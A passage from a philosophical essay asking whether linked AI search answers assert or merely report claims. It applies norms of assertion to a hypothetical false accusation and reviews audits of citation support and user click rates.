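There is a good case for treating the linked answer as a report. Users of a search product know that it has searched, and they can see or call up the pages it used. According to Xu and Iqbal, Google designed AI Overviews so that a reader could trace every claim to a specific retrieved page. A link could then be shorthand for "according to this page", which would be tedious to repeat after every sentence. People often leave out such attributions. A reviewer who writes "The duke then murders his brother" is describing the plot of a novel, even though the sentence doesn't mention the novel. A sensible user also would not suppose that the model had looked into her case itself. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports that Google made a related argument to the Munich court, saying that users could check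 the linked sources. If the linked sentence is a report, the answer in the reliable-source variant is a true report of a false article.

Footnotes create a difficulty for this argument. A historian who writes "The bridge opened in 1931", with a footnote to the council's minutes, has asserted that the bridge opened in 1931. The footnote gives her grounds, but she is still wrong if the minutes are wrong. Her readers know that she depends entirely on documents, but that doesn't make her sentence a mere description of the minutes. A link after the sentence about Reyes could work the same way. Which of the two readings is right depends on how the system uses its sources.

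The system selects its sources. In the contradicted-source variant, the model had two pages and used the one with the accusation. Xu and Iqbal found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query, so Google's system does not simply follow the ranking that users see. The system also selects within the pages it cites. In one of Xu and Iqbal's examples, an overview gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, although one cited page gave 2024 and another 2023. A report on both pages would have mentioned both dates. However, a press officer who picks articles for a daily digest also selects, and is still only reporting what the articles say. Selection makes the system (or its provider) responsible for the choice of sources, which is a lesser responsibility than being answerable for the truth of their claims.

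Rewording doesn't settle whether the system is asserting or reporting either, since every paraphrase rewords. But rewording can introduce a claim that isn't in any source. In another of Xu and Iqbal's examples, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while the cited pages described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. The overview's claim might be an assertion, but it might equally be an inaccurate report.

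Combining sources is harder to describe as reporting. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, whose responses cited between about 7 and 15 sources on average. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that only 1% of Google's AI summaries cited only one source. Suppose one page gives the date on which Reyes left and another gives the date on which auditors found falsified records. Each half of the sentence "Reyes left a week after auditors found falsified records" has a source, but the sentence suggests a connection that appears on neither page. If that suggestion has a principal, it is not the writer of either page.

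The best reason to think the linked answer is more than a report is that it answers the user's question about why Reyes left her post. Even "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed" would offer the dismissal as the likely reason, but the reporting verb would serve as a warning that the speaker was relying on the newspaper. The linked sentence offers the same reason without that warning. It also fails Moore's test as flat assertions do. A link therefore looks more like the historian's footnote than like a reporting verb, except where the user has asked what a source contains or the product is presented as a summary of a particular document.

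Naming the source in the sentence matters most when the source's identity is a reason for doubt. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes how Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. "According to Germain's own blog, he won" would have been a true report, and most readers would have seen the problem at once.

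### How often the cited pages support the answer

A linked answer can be false even when the link is read as "according to this page", because the page may not contain the claim. In the unsupported-addition variant, "She was dismissed" is linked to a page about Reyes that does not contain that claim. The sentence is a false accusation if read as an assertion and a false report if read as a description of the page. Reading the link as a report therefore defends the answer only where the cited page contains the claim.

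Oumi audited AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times and found that more than half of the accurate answers were not fully supported by the linked pages. Oumi also reported that only 39% of all the overviews were both correct and fully supported, and that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims.

Some of the failures concerned the fact the user had asked about. When asked in what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, though the museum opened in 1986. According to the Miami Herald, the three links under the answer led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google correctly linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but told the user that there was no record of his induction. Even if the link is read as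 an attribution, that answer is wrong as a report of the website's content.

Oumi's 67% is well below the 89% of claims that Xu and Iqbal found to be consistent with the cited pages. Part of the gap probably comes from the methods. Oumi checked claims against the passages the links pointed to, whereas Xu and Iqbal gave their checker the full text of every page the overview cited. A claim could therefore pass their test because of a page that the overview had linked to a different sentence. The queries also differed, since Oumi used difficult factual questions and Xu and Iqbal used trending searches. Oumi's stricter comparison is a better test of whether a particular link supports a particular sentence, but it may miss support elsewhere on the linked page. Xu and Iqbal tested their checker more thoroughly, and it agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 verdicts. Of all the claims they audited,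 7.0% did not appear in the cited text, 2.7% contradicted it, and 1.4% had sources that conflicted.

Research agents, which search many times and then write a long report, more often cite pages that look relevant but don't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research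 Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

Some of these systems divide the work between several models, so the final answer relays what another model reported. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a sentence that accurately followed a note from another part of the system. The note cited an OECD report for its figures, but the figures came from other documents and the OECD report did not support them. Checking the sentence only against the note would not have revealed the error.

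Other answers have no links. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 327 of the 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions, or about 9%, cited no source. These tended to answer longer, more complex and riskier questions, where a reader has most reason to want a source. Even if a link can make a sentence a report rather than an assertion, that can't apply to these overviews.

### How often readers open the links

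Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. An AI summary appeared in 12,593 of their searches, and users clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

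These figures may miss some clicks, because the researchers collected the summaries in April, after the users had made their searches, and counted clicks only on the first three sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same data and reports that the differences between pages with and without summaries remained after controls for the form of the query and for differences between users. It does not claim that the summaries caused the differences. Xu and Iqbal cite better evidence of causation, from a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

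The low click rate weakens the argument that users could check for themselves, since hardly any of them do. It does not prove that the linked sentence is an assertion, because few people follow up a historian's footnotes either. Nor does it show that readers ignore the sources, because a reader can notice the name "Gazette" beside an answer without opening the article. But Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Until then, the linked answer about Reyes looks exactly like the unlinked one, whereas everyone who read the sentence would see the words "The Gazette reports" if it included them.

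## The knowledge norm of assertion and its rivals

If the linked sentence about Reyes is an assertion, its speaker needed something before making it, and philosophers disagree about what. The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's. He put it forward in a 1996 article and defended it at greater length in chapter 11 of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Where p is any claim, the rule is:

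> One must: assert p only if one knows p.

The rule forbids people to assert what they don't know, but it doesn't require them to announce everything they know. Reyes was not dismissed, so nobody can know that she was. The rule therefore forbids the model's answer in all five variants, however good the source.

Williamson thinks this rule is part of what makes a speech act an assertion, much as the rules of chess make a game chess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes his comparison of asserting without knowing to giving a command without the authority to do so. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, observes that all parties to the debate allow other considerations to outweigh such norms, for instance when somebody's life is at stake.

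Peter Unger had defended a closely related view in 1975, that people who assert p represent themselves as knowing p, even if p is not about them. This describes what speakers do rather than giving a rule, but Williamson's rule would explain it, because people who take part in a practice normally present themselves as following its rules. Unger's description may also fit how users interpret a chatbot. They could take "She was dismissed" as a claim to knowledge even if no norm of assertion applies to the model.

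### The question "How do you know?"

Unger's main evidence was the way people respond to assertions. If someone says that Reyes was dismissed, it is nearly always fair to ask "How do you know?", even though the speaker hasn't mentioned knowing. The speaker can't avoid the question by replying "I never claimed to know," and answering "Well, I think she was" replaces the original claim with a weaker one. Williamson added that such challenges vary in strength. "How do you know that?" questions the speaker's authority implicitly, "Do you know that?" does so openly, and "You don't know that!" rejects it.

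Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, finds the same connection in how people ask for information and decline to give it. People answer "Do you know what time it is?" the same way they answer "What time is it?" Someone who can't answer the second question may say "Sorry, I don't know", even though it was about the time, not what they know. We would expect this if speakers need knowledge to have the standing to answer.

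The best objection is that the challenge "How do you know?" is sometimes out of place. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, imagine that Mark asks Liam what John will bring for dinner. Liam says he doesn't know. Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam answers, "He'll get Indian. That's his favorite, after all." It would be very strange for Mark to ask how Liam knows, since Liam has just said that he doesn't. Yet Liam's unhedged answer seems perfectly acceptable.

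Mandelkern and Dorst also note that "Do you know that?" is an ordinary reply to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is an odd one. They infer that assertion already requires belief, so asking whether the speaker thinks the claim is true is redundant or aggressive, but asking whether they know it seeks something they have not yet conveyed. This comparison is less persuasive than the dinner example, because a defender of the knowledge norm also expects "Do you think that?" to sound hostile, as it suggests that the speaker may be lying.

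The dinner example shows that speakers can lower the standard, but Liam did so openly before he answered. The model gives no such warning to the user who asks why Reyes left her post. Most people would consider "How do you know?" a fair response to its answer, so the objection does little to justify that answer unless something else in the exchange marks it as a guess.

### "She was dismissed, but I don't know that she was"

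Moore's paradox has a version about knowledge. "She was dismissed, but I don't know that she was" could easily be true, since plenty of people lose their jobs without a given speaker knowing it, but it is absurd to assert. The knowledge norm explains the absurdity in four steps:

1. Under the norm, a speaker may assert "p, but I don't know p" only if the speaker knows the whole sentence.
2. Anyone who knows the whole sentence knows both halves, and therefore knows p.
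3. Nobody can know something false, so the second half must be true, and the speaker does not know p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Nobody can know the sentence, so nobody may assert it.

The knowledge norm forbids asserting "p, but I don't know that p" because no speaker can know it. If Kp means that the speaker knows p, then K(p and not-Kp) implies both Kp and not-Kp. The same explanation covers Moore's original sentence, "p, but I don't believe it", if knowing something involves believing it.

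This reasoning seems to prove too much. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that sentences with stronger disclaimers, such as "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost," are just as bad. If the absurdity of the knowledge version shows that assertion requires knowledge, the absurdity of this one should show that people may assert only what they would bet their lives on. But a shop assistant doesn't need to be nearly that certain to tell a customer where to find the squash.

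Williamson responds that people resist letting the standards for knowledge and certainty differ within a single context. Others accept a norm of certainty but let the required degree vary with the conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that this can work for "I wouldn't bet my life", because it has no ordinary reading on which everyone who knows something would bet their life on it. They add that people can stand by what they said after admitting they aren't completely certain. If Susanne says her car is around the corner and Jacopo asks whether she can rule out every other possibility, she can reply, "No, of course not. Still, I stand by what I said."

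Mandelkern and Dorst's own explanation is a rule they call Epistemic Posturing: while asserting p, act as if you are absolutely certain of p. The pretence lasts only as long as the speech act. A contestant on a game show can therefore answer "The war started in 1760" and add in a separate sentence that this is only a guess, but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" is still absurd. Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist, and that so far it only summarises the observations. The knowledge norm at least offers a reason for the cases it covers. But it does not cover the sentences about certainty, and an explanation that covers all the cases might make the knowledge norm unnecessary.

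The difference between one speech act and two also matters for chatbots' general warnings. A notice at the bottom of the screen that the system can make mistakes is a separate statement from "She was dismissed", so it does not turn that sentence into a Moorean absurdity. For the same reason, the sentence itself still sounds certain despite the notice.

### Lottery tickets

Suppose a friend holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets and a single winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has heard the result. The probability that the ticket lost is 99.95%, yet many people think it would be wrong to tell the friend flatly, "Your ticket has lost." Adding more tickets raises the probability without making the assertion any better, so the problem can't be that the claim isn't probable enough on the speaker's evidence. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker does not know that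 the ticket has lost.

But people do say such things. In another of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, Miriam says she won't save for retirement because she has entered the lottery instead, and Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Miriam has one ticket in 2,000, the same odds as in the first case, yet Lucy's remark seems reasonable.

A defender of the knowledge norm could reply that Lucy is making a prediction, and that predictions have a weaker norm. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to separate predictions from assertions without appealing to the norms in dispute. They also describe an election in which the votes are in but uncounted. People can still use the past tense, one insisting that Eric Adams won and another that Maya Wiley did. This example is more relevant to Reyes, whose departure is also in the past.

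The bad lottery assertion may also be misleading for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The friend already knows the odds, so "Your ticket has lost" would be worth saying only if the speaker had heard the result. Lucy's remark doesn't suggest that she has heard the result, because its purpose is to get Miriam to save. This Gricean explanation accounts for both reactions, while the knowledge norm alone accounts only for the first. The lottery argument is therefore probably the weakest of the three.

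People who read in a careful newspaper that a bridge has closed ordinarily say that they know it has closed, even though the newspaper probably gets more than one story in 2,000 wrong. They would not say that they know a lottery ticket has lost based on the odds alone. One likely reason is that the report depends on what happened to the bridge, whereas the odds are the same whether or not the ticket won. A model that answered "She was dismissed" merely because most inspectors who leave suddenly have been dismissed would be relying on odds in the same way. An article about Reyes is supposed to provide evidence that depends on what happened to Reyes, but in the reliable-source variant it does not, because the reporter's information came from what had happened to somebody else.

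### The rival norms

The least demanding change to Williamson's rule is to require only truth, so that one must assert p only if p is true. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that this requirement, together with norms that govern all speech acts, explains the evidence better than a requirement of knowledge. His main examples are predictions, and claims about the past worked out without direct evidence, which can seem acceptable even though the speaker does not know them. The obvious worry is that the truth norm permits lucky guesses. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, report the usual view that someone who has merely guessed that p shouldn't say it, even if it is true. A defender of the truth norm can reply that people who must say only true things should have evidence for what they say, so the guesser is at fault for risking a false assertion.

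The belief norm is *assert only what you believe*. One argument for it is that speakers can stand by an assertion after admitting uncertainty, but not after denying that they believe it. Susanne could admit uncertainty and still stand by what she said about her car. But if Catherine says that John will bring Indian food and then denies that she thinks he will, she can't stand by her claim.

Igor Douven's rational credibility norm requires that p be rationally credible to the speaker, meaning that the speaker's evidence makes p worthy of belief. The speaker need not believe p, and p need not be true. Douven argues that this norm accounts for most of the linguistic evidence as well as the knowledge norm does, and is simpler. The norm does not by itself rule out assertions about lottery tickets or Moorean sentences, so he has to explain in some other way what is wrong with them.

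Jonathan Kvanvig defends a justified belief norm, on which you should assert p only if you justifiably believe p. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, he examines Williamson's two major arguments and concludes that knowledge is not the norm of assertion. Requiring justification instead is attractive because a speaker who has excellent evidence but turns out to be wrong doesn't seem to have done anything improper. The neighbour who repeats the Gazette's story at lunch is such a speaker. But something is still wrong with what he said, and Kvanvig has to explain this without saying that the neighbour broke the norm.

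Jennifer Lackey's reasonable-belief norm has two clauses. One should assert p only if

1. it is reasonable for one to believe p, and
2. if one asserted p, one would do so at least partly because it is reasonable for one to believe p.

Her best-known argument uses speakers who seem right to assert what their evidence supports even though they don't believe it. The second clause excludes people who have good grounds but speak for unrelated reasons. If a neighbour with a grudge had read the Gazette but would have spread the accusation anyway, he would meet the first clause but not the second.

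Mandelkern and Dorst propose the weakest standard. Their norm is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion, and they think belief requires very little. On their view, to believe something is roughly for it to follow from your best guess. Liam can believe and assert that John will bring Indian food even if Liam considers it only 55% likely. Claire holds 500 of 2,000 lottery tickets, so she has a one-in-four chance of winning, but "It'll be Claire" is still a normal answer to "Who do you think is going to win?"

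Mandelkern and Dorst explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring something for dinner" is nearly certain but gives Mark almost no information, whereas "He'll bring Indian" is much more useful but could be false. How much risk is acceptable varies with the setting. A witness under oath shouldn't say whatever seems most likely, but a customer looking for the squash is usually glad of a good guess.

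Other philosophers also let the standard vary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg ties it to what participants can reasonably take one another to believe about their interests, their need for information, and the likely quality of the information available. Knowledge may be the default, but some conversations require less and others perhaps more. Keith DeRose keeps the knowledge norm but reaches a similar result by letting the standard for "knows" change with the context. Either approach could let a chatbot guess freely about who will win an election but require much stronger grounds for accusing a named inspector of fraud.

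### The norms applied to Reyes

To compare these norms without first settling whether a model has beliefs, imagine a clerk who has exactly the model's pages and background information and gives the same answer, "She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records." The clerk believes this in every case except the conflict with training, in which he remembers that she retired and still thinks so. Assume also that one article in a reputable newspaper, with nothing against it, is enough to make the accusation reasonable to believe. (Someone who thinks accusations need more support should change the affected entries to "No".)

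The last column adds a case in which the Gazette's reporter confuses the two inspectors just as before, but Reyes really was dismissed for falsifying records. No one at the newspaper knows this, so the article is true by luck.

| May the clerk assert it? | Reliable source | Weak source | Contradicted source | Conflict with training | Unsupported addition | Gazette right by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
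| Knowledge | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Truth | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rational credibility | Yes | No | No | Depends on the evidence | No | Yes |
| Justified belief | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reasonable belief | Yes | No | No | Depends on the evidence | No | Yes |
| Mandelkern and Dorst | Yes | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | No | No | Yes |

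In the conflict with training, the two uncertain entries depend on whether the article outweighs the clerk's memory. It probably doesn't if he remembers a retirement party, but it may if he has only a vague impression that she retired. For Mandelkern and Dorst, the clerk's best guess could be that she was dismissed even if the source were an anonymous blog. That might be good enough for gossip, but not for an answer that could ruin someone's reputation. They also assume that people match their beliefs to their evidence, so they would not allow the unsupported addition. The simple belief norm permits it because the clerk sincerely believes it. This counts against using that norm for AI answers, since a speaker who has mixed up two people would not violate it.

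The norms disagree most sharply in the reliable-source variant, where the knowledge and truth norms forbid the assertion and the others permit it. For the weak and contradicted sources, the knowledge norm has the same result as the three norms that require good evidence. A provider that wanted its system to stop repeating anonymous accusations, or to stop ignoring a page that contradicts them, would not have to decide which of these norms is correct.

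In the lucky case, the clerk's claim is true, but he does not know that it is. He reads the same article and writes the same sentence as in the reliable-source variant, so it is odd that he violates the truth norm in one case and not the other. The knowledge norm gives the same result in both cases, as do the norms that require reasonable belief. But the knowledge norm faces a similar difficulty in another case. Suppose Reyes was dismissed and the reporter had read her personnel file. The clerk would have the same information, but he would now know the claim and be permitted to assert it, so his compliance with the knowledge norm depends on what happened in the newspaper's office.

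Defenders of the norm accept this consequence. They say that someone who reasonably but wrongly thought he knew something has broken the rule but has an excuse. For AI systems, the consequence is that a provider can make violations rarer by checking the retrieved text, but no check can guarantee compliance.

Douven's and Lackey's norms give the same verdicts in the table because the clerk speaks partly because of his evidence. They could give different verdicts on a system that repeats whatever the top result contains. In the reliable-source variant, the Gazette makes the accusation reasonable to believe, which satisfies Douven's norm and Lackey's first clause. But the system would have repeated the anonymous blog just as readily, so it is hard to say that it gave the answer because the claim was reasonable to believe. On Lackey's norm, the system is then at fault even when its source is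 good.

### What it would mean for a model to know a retrieved claim

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, but most accept that knowing something requires being right about it, and not merely by luck. Leaving belief aside for now, one can ask whether a model's answer meets those two conditions. A retrieved claim can be true by luck in at least three ways.

The source may have been right by luck, as the Gazette is in the last column of the table. The search may also have involved luck. Suppose Reyes was dismissed and the Gazette reported it carefully, but a dozen other sites say that she retired, and the model found the article only because its query happened to contain the word "dismissed". It could easily have found one of the other sites and given the wrong answer. Luck may also enter when the model writes the answer. If it confuses Reyes with the other inspector, and Reyes happens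 to have been dismissed as well, its sentence is true, but nothing in the pages led it to the truth about her.

A provider can test for the second and third kinds of luck. It could rephrase the question, run it several times, and see whether the answer changes. It could also remove the article and check whether the accusation disappears from the answer. These tests would not detect a lucky reporter, because the Gazette's article would keep leading to the same answer however the question was phrased. Only someone who investigated how the newspaper got the story could find that mistake.

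A model could be said to know a retrieved claim, in this limited sense, if the source was right for good reasons, the search would not easily have led elsewhere, and the answer depended on the source's content. Many answers about well-documented matters probably meet these conditions. The reliable-source answer about Reyes does not meet the first, because the claim is false and the reporter had no good reason to believe it of her. Williamson's norm makes knowledge necessary for assertion but does not make every kind of knowledge sufficient, so it leaves open whether knowledge from a single article would entitle a speaker to make a flat assertion.

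### If the model has no beliefs

Knowing something ordinarily involves believing it. If a model has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and under the knowledge norm it may not assert anything. The norm would forbid it to say that Paris is in France, just as it forbids the accusation against Reyes. The belief norm, the justified belief norm, and Mandelkern and Dorst's norm would have the same effect, so none of these norms would help distinguish the model's good answers from its bad ones.

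The truth norm still applies even if the system has no beliefs, because a sentence can be true whatever produced it. Douven's and Lackey's norms do not require actual belief either, but they were meant for speakers who can believe things, and it isn't clear what it would be reasonable for a thing without beliefs to believe. The natural fix is to ask what it would be reasonable for the clerk to believe. Lackey's second clause would then require that the support for a claim help explain why the system produced that claim. This is close to what Wallat and colleagues called a faithful citation, and researchers can test for it without deciding whether the model believes anything.

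Someone who prefers the knowledge norm can make a similar repair by dropping the belief requirement and keeping truth and the absence of luck. The revised norm preserves the original's verdicts in the table, including the one on the lucky Gazette. But it is not quite Williamson's norm, and the arguments from challenges and Moorean sentences do not directly support it, because those arguments concern speakers who can know things.

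### Which norm fits language models' judgments

Even if models have no beliefs, they can judge what speakers may say. The October 2026 paper *Assertion and Belief*, discussed earlier, also tested which norm those judgments fit. The twelve models tested were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each run with its reasoning mode on and off.

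They first used 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", to build three kinds of sentence: a coherent one, a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that") and a plain contradiction ("but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often, which suggests that the models had not just memorised one wording.

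The second part described a speaker, Robin, in twelve situations that differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing with her words. For each situation, the model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say p, not-p, that she didn't know, or the Moorean sentence. The researchers compared these ratings with what four imaginary speakers would say. The first could say anything true. The second followed special rules for acts such as reading aloud and teasing, and could otherwise say anything true. The third and fourth followed the same special rules, but when asserting, one followed a belief norm and the other a justification norm, which allows a speaker to assert only what her evidence justifies.

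The justification and belief norms differ in the case of a glass skywalk. Robin has engineering evidence that the skywalk is safe, and it is safe, but it frightens her and she believes that it isn't. She may say that it is safe under the justification norm, and that it isn't under the belief norm. Every model treated "It is not safe" as something Robin might say, except one small K2 model whose result without reasoning was unclear. Across all the situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models agreed most with the belief norm, by a wider margin when they used reasoning. The K2 models agreed equally with both norms when they used reasoning.

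The models did not apply the belief norm consistently. When asked to infer Robin's situation from the Moorean sentence, they often considered situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would never have said it. With reasoning on, they considered 27% to 58% of the situations their ratings had ruled out, depending on the model family.

The paper did not test a knowledge norm, but the skywalk result fits one badly. Robin can't know that the skywalk is unsafe, because it is safe, yet the models still predicted that she might say it was unsafe. However, the models were rating what Robin was likely to say, not what she ought to say. People often assert things they shouldn't, so the prediction may be accurate. The ratings also don't show what standard a model applies to its own answers to users.

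In one situation, which resembles the weak-source variant, a sign reads p, but Robin doesn't trust it, hasn't checked and has no view. The smallest Qwen model, with reasoning on, gave 83% of its rating to "I don't know" and 7% to p. None of the situations resembles the reliable-source variant, in which a speaker has good evidence for something false and believes it. The knowledge norm and the norms of reasonable or justified belief disagree about that case, so the study can't show which side the models' judgments would favour.

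## Isolated second-hand knowledge

Suppose again that the Gazette's reporter had read Reyes's personnel file and got the story right. The clerk, whose only source is the article, then knows why she left. He can say "She was dismissed" without violating the knowledge norm, but it doesn't follow that he is entitled to say it.

Lackey (2011), in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*, argues that speakers can know something and still lack the authority to assert it. Knowledge is second-hand in her sense if the speaker has it only from someone else's word, and isolated if the speaker knows little or nothing else about the matter. She objects only to asserting such knowledge when the hearer has a right to expect the speaker to have more than that.

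### The doctor and the reference letter

In Lackey's main case, an oncologist named Matilda orders an ultrasound and an MRI for Derek, who has intense abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so her colleague Nancy reviews them. They have only a moment to talk before Derek's appointment, so Nancy tells Matilda her diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, without describing the results or giving her reasons. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is true and Nancy is reliable, but Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't have stated it flatly, because an oncologist should be able to explain a diagnosis, at least in part, to her own patient.

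*Norms of Assertion* (Carter and Gordon 2011) discusses a second case of Lackey's. Josie writes in a letter of recommendation that a student, Mitchell, has very polished writing skills. She has taught him for a few weeks and has never seen his writing, but a trustworthy colleague has told her about it. Other cases involve no experts, as when someone recommends food or a film on another person's word, without having tried it.

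Applied to Matilda, the argument runs as follows:

1. Matilda knows that Derek has pancreatic cancer.
2. It is improper for her to assert this flatly to him.
3. The impropriety lies in her epistemic position, that is, in her grounds for the claim, and not in tactlessness or some other fault.
4. If knowing a claim always put a speaker in a good enough epistemic position to assert it, nobody who knew a claim could have this fault.
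5. Therefore, knowing a claim does not always put a speaker in a good enough epistemic position to assert it.

Lackey is arguing against the claim that knowledge is sufficient for proper assertion. Williamson's rule makes knowledge only necessary, much as a driver needs a licence but may need more than that to drive a bus. So even if Lackey is right, Matilda hasn't broken Williamson's rule. But anyone who thinks knowledge is the only epistemic requirement on assertion has to defend its sufficiency. Williamson prefers a single rule because it would be simpler, but Carter and Gordon complain that he gives no further argument for having only one.

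Most rival norms face the same difficulty. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a speaker who knows something will generally also meet weaker requirements, such as truth or justified belief. Matilda seems to meet even Lackey's reasonable-belief norm, since it is reasonable for her to believe Nancy and she speaks for that reason. If her assertion is still epistemically improper, then meeting that norm isn't enough to make an assertion proper either.

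### Whether Matilda knows, and whether she does anything wrong

Critics have attacked each of the first three premises. Some deny that Matilda knows the diagnosis. This objection is attractive in the original version, where Nancy is only a medical student, but Lackey later made her a very competent colleague. Even so, *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough* (Simion 2016) traces the sense that something is wrong to the reliability of Matilda's source. On this view, she needs more support of the same kind for the diagnosis. But however reliable Nancy is, some readers will still feel that Matilda, as Derek's oncologist, should have looked at his results.

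*Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) defends experts who assert what they know only second-hand. It describes Sarah, a haematologist whose laboratory usually sends her just the result of a blood test. It includes the underlying data only when the test is hard to interpret, because in straightforward cases she would spend time reaching the same conclusion. Sarah can surely rely on the laboratory's result to tell a patient that he is anaemic. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, likewise spent much of the COVID-19 pandemic announcing findings that other people had worked out. His critics had many complaints, but they didn't object to his doing this. Bird and Hills argue that science could hardly function if experts had to check everything they assert.

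They also imagine a conversation in which Matilda tries to obey Lackey's restriction. She tells Derek that Nancy's analysis indicates cancer, that Nancy is reliable, that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever somebody knows is true. Then she refuses to tell him whether he has cancer. The conversation makes the restriction look absurd, but Derek does learn from it that the judgement was Nancy's, which a flat statement that he has cancer would have hidden.

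Bird and Hills suggest that whether this matters depends on what the speaker and hearer have agreed to, explicitly or not. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager called Smith testifies to a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It was part of his job to monitor the shuttle, but he has neglected it and knows the cause only because a co-worker told him that morning. The committee may well feel cheated, since it invited him to apply his expertise to exactly that question. Bird and Hills compare him with Jones, an engineer who mentions the Challenger in passing while advising on the design of a nuclear plant. She too knows the cause only from colleagues, but nobody would mind. (They speculate that they don't share Lackey's reaction to Matilda because they use a national health service, and that patients who pay a specialist's fees might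 expect the specialist to do the work herself.)

### Whether the fault is epistemic

Benton (2016), in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, mainly challenges the third premise. He first asks whose opinion Derek wants. If Derek wants the opinion of any competent oncologist, he has received Nancy's through Matilda. If he wants Matilda's own opinion, her flat statement misleads him about whose opinion it is.

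Benton then has Nancy come to the appointment but changes nothing else. Matilda says the same words to Derek on the same grounds, but this no longer seems wrong, because Nancy can answer his questions. Since Matilda's relation to the diagnosis hasn't changed, that relation can't have been the problem.

One could defend Lackey by saying that Matilda and Nancy now speak as a pair. However, Matilda could also speak for both of them when Nancy is absent, for instance by starting with "I've spoken with my colleague". A more promising defence, which Benton also considers, is a rule that experts may assert something flatly only if they know it and have good reason to believe that someone can explain to the hearer on the spot why it is so. This rule gives the expected verdict whether or not Nancy is in the room. But Benton replies that, under this rule, the fault no longer lies in Matilda's grounds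 for the diagnosis. The rule is also too strict, because if Matilda were alone, she could tell Derek the diagnosis, explain that she hasn't yet reviewed all the results, and arrange another appointment to go through them.

Lackey had considered a similar disclaimer and thought that Derek would still be right to feel "resentful, even incensed". Benton answers that any remaining resentment would be moral or professional, because doctors should give such news when the patient can find out more. He seems right, since the disclaimer removes the false impression that Matilda has assessed the results, and Derek's remaining complaint is mostly about how the hospital treats its patients.

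Peter Milne had made a related objection, that Matilda fails in her social role but not epistemically. According to Carter and Gordon, Lackey replies that this reverses the explanation, since medical institutions disapprove of such assertions because the assertions are epistemically poor. If the institutions began to allow them, she argues, patients would lose their reason for consulting specialists.

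That reply is less effective against Simion, who distinguishes epistemic norms from norms that merely mention knowledge or evidence. "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its purpose is to keep people alive. In a case of Jessica Brown's, a man knows that his friend's wife is having an affair but waits until he is absolutely sure before telling his friend. Brown takes this to show that high stakes raise the epistemic standard for assertion. Simion thinks the man needs more certainty out of concern for his friend, while the epistemic norm stays the same. Lackey worries that this distinction makes it nearly impossible to tell which kind of norm an example supports. Simion answers that we can look at the goal the norm serves, but this doesn't settle Matilda's case, because an explanation would help Derek both to choose a treatment and to judge whether the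 diagnosis is correct.

### What an explanation would add

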